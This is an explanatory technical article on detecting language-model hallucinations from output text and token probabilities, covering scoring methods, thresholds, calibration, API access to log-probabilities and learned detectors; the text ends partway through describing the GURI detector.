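# Detecting AI hallucinations from output text and confidence scores: what black-box and gray-box monitors can and cannot do

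## What is a hallucination monitor, and how does it turn a score into a verdict?

A hallucination monitor gives each answer from a language model in use a numerical score for the risk that the answer is false. A language model is a computer program that continues text, producing an answer to a question one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of their answers are false, and the false ones usually read as smoothly as the true ones. If an answer's score passes a cut-off, the system can withhold the answer, attach a warning or send it for checking.

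### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) divides this process into stages. The program turns the input text into numbers, and many layers of computation combine them into a representation of the text so far. From this representation, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. When the program draws tokens at random, the same question can yield different answers.

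The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed in the light of the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Programs usually work with the logarithm of each token's probability, called its log-probability or logprob. Logprobs are added instead of multiplied, so the three logprobs here, −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, sum to −1.02.

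These are probabilities of wordings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", although there is no doubt about the city.

Training adjusts the model until its probabilities fit a very large body of human writing. Most of that writing is grammatical and confident, so the model's output is too. The most probable continuation tends to be true when the training text repeats a fact many times. If the fact appears once or never, the model still computes a probability for every possible token, and the program still picks one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January,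 but his birthday is in autumn. All three replies followed the requested format, and none expressed any doubt.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower limit on how often a model gets them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first round of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for that answer, so a guess can only help the score.

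The wording of an answer gives readers little help in spotting errors. Older language models often wrote nonsense, which made their errors obvious, as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) points out, but current models rarely do. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024), users tended to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

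### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term covers factual errors, such as naming Dammam as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and statements that depart from a source the user supplied or the system retrieved. Researchers call the first kind factuality errors and the second kind faithfulness errors.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, define faithfulness and factuality by the evidence a statement is checked against. For faithfulness the evidence is the source text, and for factuality it is the state of the world at a given time. The evidence can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. An answer can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797.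 The addition may well be true, but it is unsupported because the reference text does not mention it. Conversely, an accurate summary of a medical leaflet that lists an outdated dose is faithful to the leaflet but factually wrong.

The literature also uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but less consistently. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination extrinsic when it adds something the source does not contain, whereas Kalai and colleagues use the term for one that contradicts the training data or external reality.

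Answers that admit uncertainty should be counted separately, because otherwise a model that declined every question would appear to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detection methods, labels every answer as correct, hallucination or abstention, and drops the abstentions before comparing the methods.

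A wrong answer with a hedge, such as "It may have been 1987, but I am not sure," is harder to classify. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that only confident errors should be called hallucinations, and that a suitably hedged error is a hypothesis for the user to consider. This fits the definition above, which requires the model to present the statement as fact, but someone still has to judge how much hedging is enough.

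### Levels of access

The signals a monitor can compute depend on its operator's access to the model. A black-box monitor has access only to the input and output text. It can repeat a question and compare the answers, or prompt the model to state its confidence.

A gray-box monitor also has some of the probabilities the model gave to its words. According to *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026), a gray-box interface typically returns, at each step, the probability of the token the model produced and a short list of the most likely candidates with their probabilities. The paper's detector normally uses the top ten. The monitor cannot see the rest of the probability distribution over the model's vocabulary.

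White-box methods read the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this usually means running the model on one's own machines. The owners of closed commercial models do not allow that.

Gray-box access is also shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI's interface returned up to 20 candidate tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google withdrew log-probabilities starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

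Papers define "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" differently. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), for example, calls methods that read token probabilities "white-box". Anyone comparing papers has to check what each method reads and not rely on the label.

### From a score to a verdict

Whatever access a monitor has, it uses a formula or a small trained model to turn the available signals into a single number, the risk score. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be false, and the monitor flags the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Almost any signal can be converted into a risk score. For example, reversing the sign of the average log-probability turns a low value into a high risk, and a stated confidence of 80% becomes a risk of 0.2.

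Some scores apply to the question rather than the answer, a distinction Kang and colleagues draw. If a monitor measures how much ten replies to a question disagree, all ten receive the same score, including any that are right. In a long answer, each sentence or claim may need its own score, since a biography can get the profession right and the birthplace wrong. The operator decides what to do after a flag. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, mention declining to answer, warning the user and looking the matter up.

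The table below shows ten invented answers, in order of risk score, and the verdicts of a monitor with its threshold at 0.90.

| Answer | Risk score | In fact | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | false | flagged | error caught |
| B | 0.96 | false | flagged | error caught |
| C | 0.93 | true | flagged | false alarm |
| D | 0.91 | false | flagged | error caught |
| E | 0.88 | true | passed | correct |
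| F | 0.85 | true | passed | correct |
| G | 0.82 | false | passed | miss |
| H | 0.78 | true | passed | correct |
| I | 0.74 | true | passed | correct |
| J | 0.70 | true | passed | correct |

Four of the ten answers are false, so the base rate, the share of false answers before any monitoring, is 40%. The monitor lets through one of the four false answers, G, which is called a miss. It also flags one of the six true answers, C, which is called a false alarm.

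Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the monitor miss more false answers. At 0.80 the monitor catches all four false answers but also flags C, E and F, which are true. At 0.95 it raises no false alarms but misses D and G. Chauhan chooses the threshold with a standard rule, Youden's J, which is the share of false answers flagged minus the share of true answers flagged. The best threshold is the one with the highest J. In the table that is 0.90, where J is 3/4 − 1/6, or 0.58, compared with 0.50 at both of the alternatives. The rule gives the two error rates equal weight, regardless of how much harm a miss or a false alarm does in practice. It also needs a set of answers that someone has already checked for truth.

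Researchers mostly compare monitors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random false answer gets a higher risk score than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four false answers and six true ones in the table form 24 pairs. False answers A and B each outscore all six true answers, D outscores five, and G outscores three. The false answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so the invented monitor would be a good one.

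Its scores are still badly wrong if read as probabilities. The ten scores average 0.855, which would mean eight or nine false answers, but there are four. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. The AUROC is unaffected by this failure because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. A minimal demand is that the average forecast match the share of rainy days. A stricter one is that it rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, on 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and so on. Suppose someone halves every score in the table. The order and the AUROC stay the same, and the average falls to 0.43, close to the true 0.40, so the minimal demand is nearly met. The stricter one is not: the top four answers now have an average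 risk of 0.47 although three of them are false, and the other six average 0.40 although only one is. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test of calibration.)

Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking either. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and a score that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong answers. In the table, all ten rows would have a risk of 0.40, the AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would flag every row or none.

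The base rate doesn't affect the AUROC or the two error rates, but it does affect how likely a flagged answer is to be false. In the table, three of the four flagged answers are false. If the monitor had the same error rates on a model that was wrong only 4% of the time, about five in six flagged answers would be true.

### Where the idea came from, and what it assumes

Uncertainty estimates for generated text predate today's chatbots. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) measured the uncertainty of single tokens and whole sequences to detect errors in machine translation and speech recognition. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) linked uncertainty specifically to hallucination in image captions and in text generated from data. It also proposed penalizing uncertain continuations while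 the model writes.

Methods of this kind need the probabilities, which ChatGPT did not provide at launch. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore uses only text, checking each sentence of an answer against further answers to the same prompt. In the same year, Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024, with a variant that needs only text.

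All these methods assume that a model's output will show when its training did not make one continuation clearly more likely than the rest. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentioned the footballer gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so the probability is spread over many words and the one the model generates is likely to be wrong. A gray-box monitor can measure that spread from the probabilities. A black-box monitor can detect it by running the same prompt again, because repeated draws from a flat distribution differ, as the three birthdays did. Methods that ask the model how sure it is also assume that its stated confidence reflects this spread.

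When a model lacks the information to answer correctly, its output tends to show signs of uncertainty, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

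## What can the monitor see, and what is hidden from it?

A monitor outside the model always has the answer and usually has the prompt, including any instructions the operator placed before the user's question. In some applications it also has a source document, such as a leaflet the user wants summarized. It can then check each sentence of the answer against the document, which tests whether the answer is faithful to the document but not whether the document is right. Some services also supply log-probabilities for the answer's tokens and for a few alternatives to each token.

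The monitor can gather more material by repeating the question or passing the answer to another model. How useful the repeats are depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. The model computes a raw score zᵢ for each candidate token i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Log-probabilities refer to a temperature (T) of 1. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1 have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. At T = 0, the program always picks the most likely token. A monitor that looks for disagreement between repeated answers therefore finds less at a low temperature, even though the model is the same.

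### What the monitor cannot know

The monitor has no access to most of the probability distribution, any hidden reasoning, the activations, the training data or the facts themselves, all of which bear on whether an answer is true.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the developer may withhold that text. This also makes the probabilities of the answer less informative. Suppose that in 60 of 100 attempts at a question the reasoning arrives at the year 1987, and in the other 40 at 1989. The model then copies the year into its answer with a probability close to 1, because the reasoning already contains it. The log-probabilities of the final answer would show no trace of the split. In symbols, with r standing for a reasoning text,

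p(answer | question) = Σᵣ p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

and the log-probabilities of the answer give only the last factor, for the one reasoning text the model happened to write. To find the split, the monitor would have to ask again.

The activations contain information that is missing from the output. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with a yes or a no. They scored each answer in two ways. One score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The other came from a probe, a small program trained to predict correctness from the activations at the same step. If a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, using the probe's ranking would catch more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points.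 But the probe had to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. When it was trained on one dataset and applied to the other, it ranked answers worse than the yes-or-no score in five of six cases.

Models tend to get facts wrong when those facts are rare in the training data. The developers of most commercial models do not publish that data, so a monitor cannot check how often a fact appears in it and has to infer from the output how well the training covered a subject.

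Most basically, the monitor cannot see the facts that make an answer true or false. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026. If a minister resigns in December 2026 and a user asks, with web search off, who holds the post, the resignation does not affect the model's output or any score computed from it. If the model names that minister, the answer is true the day before the resignation and false the day after. Only evidence from outside the model, such as a recent document, can distinguish the two cases.

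### Which models return log-probabilities

The table combines the list in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* with OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 models.

| Model | Version date | Log-probabilities | Most candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
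| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | in some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | in some configurations | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | no | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | only with reasoning off | not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | no | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | no | – |
| Claude, all models | – | never | – |

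The GPT-6 entries follow from a rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Developers choose how much reasoning the model does, and at any setting other than "none" they must remove the log-probability options from their requests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so a monitor cannot get log-probabilities from them. The other three models have one, but an operator who selects it turns off reasoning. The same rule requires developers to remove the temperature option. A black-box monitor can still ask GPT-6 Astra the same question ten times, but it cannot adjust how much the answers vary.

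*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud service in July 2025 and described the model's reasoning as "no longer a black box". Google later withdrew them from its Gemini 3 models and has since released Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the feature in general terms and warns that the options differ by model, so an operator should send a test request before building a monitor on it.

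Outside these three companies, some models are served with log-probabilities and others without. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent requests to every endpoint (one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to the models of more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, with between 5 and 20 candidates per token. These included all of xAI's models and many open-weight ones, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the whole distribution and the activations.

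For most of the newest closed models, the monitor therefore has only the text to work with. This may not matter much for some tasks. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* finds that when recent GPT models judge summaries, their stated confidence is a more robust signal than token probabilities.

### Identical requests, different numbers

The log-probabilities a service returns vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probability of each candidate token fluctuated around an average. Random choice of tokens cannot explain this, because the model computes the probabilities before the program chooses a token. One cause is that a service processes many users' requests together, and the batch affects the order of the arithmetic, which affects the rounding. Another is that successive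 requests may run on different hardware.

A monitor with a fixed threshold can therefore pass an answer close to the cut-off on one request and flag it on the next, even though the question and the wording of the answer are the same. Averaging the score over several requests would make it steadier, but each request costs money.

The text can vary too. Google Cloud warns that output can still vary somewhat at a temperature of 0, and that fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee identical output. Gulati and Wunder ran open models on their own machine and always took the most likely token, yet they got exactly the same text again only about 47% of the time. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their computed scores can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. A difference in wording between two answers is therefore weak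 evidence that the model is uncertain, unless the meaning differs too.

Providers can cause larger shifts. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared each day's average log-probabilities with the next day's. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. The method cannot distinguish a new model version from a change in hardware or software, and no provider confirmed the details of a change. Either kind of change can make a threshold obsolete, because the operator chose it using answers from the earlier system.

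### Only the top of the distribution

A model's vocabulary often has 100,000 tokens or more, but a service returns probabilities for at most 20 of them. Whether the missing probabilities matter depends on which confidence score the monitor uses.

Gulati and Wunder tested this by computing their yes-or-no score from the full distribution and again from only the top 20 tokens, as an outside customer would have to. If neither "yes" nor "no" was in the top 20, they set the score to a neutral 0.5. The largest change in AUROC across the six combinations was 0.000092. In four of the six they never needed the neutral value, and in the worst case they needed it for 7 of 4,883 answers. The limit made little difference because the score uses only "yes" and "no", which are nearly always the most likely tokens when the prompt asks for one of them. They did not test the cap of five tokens that applies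 to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it would probably do little harm to this score either.

A score that depends on the whole distribution is more exposed. The standard example is entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is a sum over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a service returns only five candidates, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The remaining 0.55 belongs to tokens the monitor cannot see, and it can infer only that none of them has a probability above 0.05. The entropy is 2.6 if eleven tokens share the 0.55 equally, and 7.7 if 100,000 tokens do. If the five visible probabilities instead add up to 0.999, the unseen tokens can add no more than about 0.02 to the entropy, so the truncated list gives almost the exact value.

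Truncation therefore hides the most information when the model's prediction is spread out, as after "John Smith is a". The monitor can still distinguish a spread-out prediction from a concentrated one, because the visible probabilities add up to 0.45 in the first example and 0.999 in the second. It has much less information for ranking one spread-out prediction against another.

Methods that track one token have a related problem when that token drops off the list. Chauvin and colleagues substitute the lowest log-probability the service returned, since the missing value cannot be higher. In the example above, they would assign a probability of 0.05 to a token whose true probability might be 0.04 or one in a million.

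### What each kind of check costs

Log-probabilities come with the answer, so they need no extra model call. A confidence stated in the same reply adds only a few tokens. The other checks need separate calls. This rough comparison assumes a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer at OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, which is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The answer then costs 1.5 cents, before any reasoning tokens. The first row applies only to services that return log-probabilities, which excludes GPT-6 Astra.

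| Check | Extra calls | Extra cost | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log-probabilities | 0 | none | almost none |
| Confidence stated in the same reply (10 tokens) | 0 | 0.05 cents | a few tokens |
| Nine further answers | 9 | 13.5 cents | small if all ten run at once, plus the comparison |
| Verdict from a second model at the same price (800 tokens in, 5 out) | 1 | 0.8 cents | one short call after the answer is complete |

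The row for further answers does not include the work of comparing them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a monitor that uses a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing may need many more calls, though a small, cheap model can handle them. The second model's verdict is cheap here because that model reads a lot and writes little. If it reasons at length first, the cost and delay both rise.

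If a long source document adds 20,000 tokens to the input, the second model's verdict costs another 20 cents and the nine further answers cost another $1.80 in total. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has stored from an earlier request, which could reduce the $1.80 to 18 cents.

An operator can also reserve the expensive check for answers that look doubtful on a cheap one. Gulati and Wunder use a simple formula for a scheme of this kind, in which the system draws k new answers for a share b of the questions. The average number of answers it generates per question is

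1 + k × b

If the model generates five new answers for only a tenth of the questions, it averages 1.5 answers per question, compared with 6 if it does so for every question. The first, less compute-intensive check has to pick the right tenth, because a false answer that passes it never reaches the second check.

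## What do the probabilities of an answer's words say about its truth?

Where a service supplies log-probabilities, a monitor can turn them into a risk score with one line of arithmetic, and no other signal takes less computation to get. Suppose a model answers a question about a writer with "She died in 1987", where each word is one token and the tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3. The model's uncertainty is mostly about the year rather than the phrasing.

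### The basic scores

Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of an answer's n tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Four common scores can be calculated directly from these probabilities.

| Score | Formula | "She died in 1987" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.205 |
| Mean log-probability | (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n | −0.396 |
| Perplexity | exp(−mean log-probability) | 1.49 |
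| Lowest token probability | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 0.3 |

Perplexity restates the mean log-probability on a more readable scale. It is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and 10 if the model was choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. A high perplexity indicates high risk, as does a low value of any of the other three scores.

A fifth score, token entropy (−Σ p ln p, as before), also uses the probabilities of tokens the model did not write. For the year, it depends on how the remaining probability of 0.7 is distributed. If "1989" has all of it, the entropy is 0.61. If seven other years have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.97. The four scores in the table are the same in both cases, even though in the first case the model gave "1989" more than twice the probability of "1987" and produced "1987" by chance in sampling.

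### One doubtful word in a long answer

Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer. A 31-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.20, about the same as the four-word answer, although none of the longer answer's words is doubtful.

Mean log-probability and perplexity correct for length, but they dilute the effect of a single doubtful word. Suppose the year, still at 0.3, appears in a 40-token answer whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.95. The perplexity drops from 1.49 to 1.08. If the year also had a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would be 1.05, and ordinary differences in phrasing can easily change perplexity by more than that difference.

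The lowest token probability is 0.3 in both the short and long answers, so it picks out the year. But long answers also contain harmless low-probability tokens, such as an unusual adjective. If one harmless token in 50 has a probability below 0.3, and these occur independently, a 200-token answer has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

### Expected wording and true statements

All five scores measure how probable the wording was under the model. Uncertainty about a fact makes the wording less predictable, so the scores carry some information about truth. But wording is also less predictable when there are many good ways to say the same thing, as in the earlier example of two sentences about Paris.

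Correct lists can also contain low-probability words, because their items could come in any order. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) discusses a biography of the actress Taral Hicks that correctly names three of her films. If the model gives every order the same probability, the first title has a probability of 1/3, the second 1/2 and the third 1. Conversely, every token of a popular myth is easy to predict if the training text often repeats the myth in much the same words.

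The table compares these cases, counting each film title as one token and assuming that the writer did not die in 1987.

| Answer | In fact | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, 4 tokens | false | 0.205 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| Wrong year, 40 tokens | false | 0.041 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Three films in any order | true | 0.167 | 1.82 | 0.33 |
| Popular myth, 4 tokens at 0.95 | false | 0.815 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

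Judged by perplexity, the only true answer looks the riskiest and the myth looks the safest. No perplexity threshold can flag the wrong years and pass the films. Grouping repeated answers by meaning removes some of the noise from phrasing, but it requires generating several answers to the same question.

### Scoring names and dates one by one

A monitor can avoid dilution by separately scoring each entity, meaning a name, date or other unit of meaning. Yeh and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which they divided into 18,785 entities. About 15% of the entities were false. The simplest score was the average of −ln p over an entity's tokens.

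The probabilities came from 17 open models, not from ChatGPT. The researchers ran the finished biographies through these models and recorded the probability each one assigned to every token. An operator can do the same with text from a service that returns no log-probabilities. The score then measures how probable the wording is under the second model, which may have learned different facts from the model that wrote the text.

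*HalluEntity* reports that the simplest score had an AUROC of only 0.57 with Llama 3 8B as the reader. At the threshold with the best F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, the score caught 74% of the false entities, but only 18% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it also flagged about 60% of the true entities. Token entropy had the same AUROC, and only 17% of its flags were right. A more elaborate score compares the probability of alternatives that agree with the text with that of alternatives that contradict it. This score reached its best F1 by flagging every entity.

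The choice of threshold explains part of this over-flagging. When a score barely separates true from false, flagging nearly everything gives the highest F1. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms, but with an AUROC of 0.57 it would also miss most of the errors.

In most of the six model families that *HalluEntity* compares at two sizes, the larger version improved the results by less than 0.01. The choice of score mattered more. The best score, Focus, reached an AUROC of 0.78 with Llama 3 8B, but only 38% of its flags were right. Focus uses only key words, adjusts for how rare they are, and adds uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. This last step uses the model's internal attention weights, so Focus needs white-box access to the reading model.

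The errors also tended to come where the models assigned the highest probabilities. Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. The simplest score showed the opposite pattern, raising more false alarms early in a sentence and missing more errors late. For example, one biography says that the footballer Fernandinho moved to the "Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". The score gave high risk to the opening "Fernandinho began" and low risk to the club and year at the end. After "Ukrainian club", only a few names are likely to follow, whether or not the player joined one of those clubs.

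### How post-training changes the probabilities

A model first learns to predict text. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This post-training makes models more useful but tends to damage the calibration of their token probabilities.

Multiple-choice questions provide the cleanest test, because one letter is the whole answer and phrasing doesn't matter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

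ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in band m, and N is the total. The error averaged about 0.06 before post-training. It averaged 0.22 for the post-trained models in the normal chat format, although they answered more questions correctly. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

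Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) why the first round of training favors calibration. The model's penalty for each token is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose it gives 70% to a kind of answer that is right 60% of the time, and the other 30% to a single alternative. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Training therefore tends to remove such errors when the model can easily learn the correction. Training on preferences rewards answers that people prefer or a scoring program rates higher, but has no comparable penalty for excess confidence.

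One study compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the original, one trained further on example conversations, and one also trained on preferences. The version trained on preferences was badly calibrated, while the other two did better. The test measured confidence as the share of repeated answers with the same meaning, so it shows that the damage to calibration extends beyond single-letter answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the wider pattern to developers optimizing accuracy without measuring calibration.

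A monitor can still be useful when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The ranking gets worse if post-training raises the probabilities of false answers more than those of true ones. An operator cannot tell from calibration error alone whether that has happened, and so has to test the ranking on checked answers from the model in use.

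### Answers written after long reasoning

As explained earlier, an answer that a model copies from its own reasoning should get probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning went wrong. There is only indirect evidence about how often wrong answers actually score that high.

Nakkiran and colleagues had models answer each question 50 times and measured how often the answers agreed, not the probabilities of the final tokens. On school mathematics problems, models without post-training were well calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. The most common answer was almost always right, yet well under 100% of the attempts produced it. The researchers attribute this to the model's inability to predict where its reasoning will lead before doing it. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on a harder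 set made up mostly of competition problems.

If the reasoning is visible, a monitor can track the answer's probability along the way. *PiCSAR* (2025) does this by computing

ln p(answer | question, r₁, …, rⱼ)

after each sentence rⱼ of the reasoning. An answer that becomes likely only in the last sentence has a different history from one that gains support throughout, even if both end near 1. Across models, a larger share of sentences at which this value peaked went with higher accuracy. The method needs the reasoning text and a model that can score a given answer after each sentence, which rules out services that hide the reasoning.

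Another approach uses the probabilities of the words in the reasoning. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) represents each token by one number for how concentrated the top of its probability distribution was, and predicts from the resulting curve whether the final answer is right. The detector uses neither the question nor the text. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns that shorter reasoning is more often correct, so a score affected by length can look like a signal of correctness. A fair test has to compare right and wrong answers with reasoning of about the same length.

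### Detectors that learn from the probabilities

Researchers can train a small network to find patterns in answers already marked true or false, instead of choosing a formula. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called LOS-Net, with about a million parameters. For each position in the answer, LOS-Net receives the highest candidate probabilities in descending order, the probability of the token the model wrote, and that token's rank among the candidates. It processes all positions together and produces one score.

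The probabilities of alternative tokens let a monitor distinguish cases in which the written token has the same probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 may have one rival at 0.5 or dozens at 0.01. A token at 0.1 may be the most likely of many weak candidates, or far less likely than another candidate.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, LOS-Net had an AUROC of 0.73 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The best simple score, chosen from the mean, minimum and maximum of the probabilities and related raw scores, had 0.63 for Mistral and 0.67 for Llama. LOS-Net's lead was far larger on IMDB film reviews, at 0.95 against 0.57 for Mistral, but that task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, which has little to do with recalling facts. A version trained without the other candidates still reached about 0.90, so most of the gain on IMDB came from training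 on labelled answers. With ten candidates per position instead of 1,000, LOS-Net's AUROC for Mistral on HotpotQA fell by only about 0.01.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) makes more use of the order in which the probabilities occur. Its detector treats the top 20 log-probabilities at each position as a time series. It adds five computed values per position, including the entropy among the alternatives and the change in uncertainty since the previous token. A recurrent network, which carries information from one position to the next, reads the series forwards and backwards. The detector then averages over the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly, so that a long answer does not hide a short stretch of uncertainty.

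HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled answers from four kinds of task (chat, summaries, question answering and descriptions of data). The test covered these four and six others, including mathematics, code and world knowledge. On macro-F1, which averages the F1 for false answers and the F1 for true ones, HALT scored 0.67 and perplexity scored 0.34, while giving every answer the same verdict would have scored 0.33.

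That comparison overstates the gap in ranking ability, because each method had to use one threshold for all ten tasks, and normal perplexity differs between tasks such as code and conversation. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source material, the AUROC was 0.71 for HALT and 0.63 for perplexity. A classifier trained only on the text of the same answers, without any probabilities, had a macro-F1 of 0.62 across the ten tasks.

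Like the HalluEntity experiments, HALT's main test used existing texts, which Llama 3.1 8B processed but had not generated. When Llama generated the answers itself, HALT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 on news summaries to 0.90 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

Both detectors ignore which words the probabilities belong to. A model torn between "big" and "small" disagrees with itself about a fact, while one torn between "big" and "huge" is only choosing a phrasing. If the probabilities match, LOS-Net and HALT receive the same input. Goldshtein and colleagues add the missing information in a detector called GURI. It works as follows:

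1. A shared program splits the text of each candidate token into standard pieces, so that tokens from different models become comparable.
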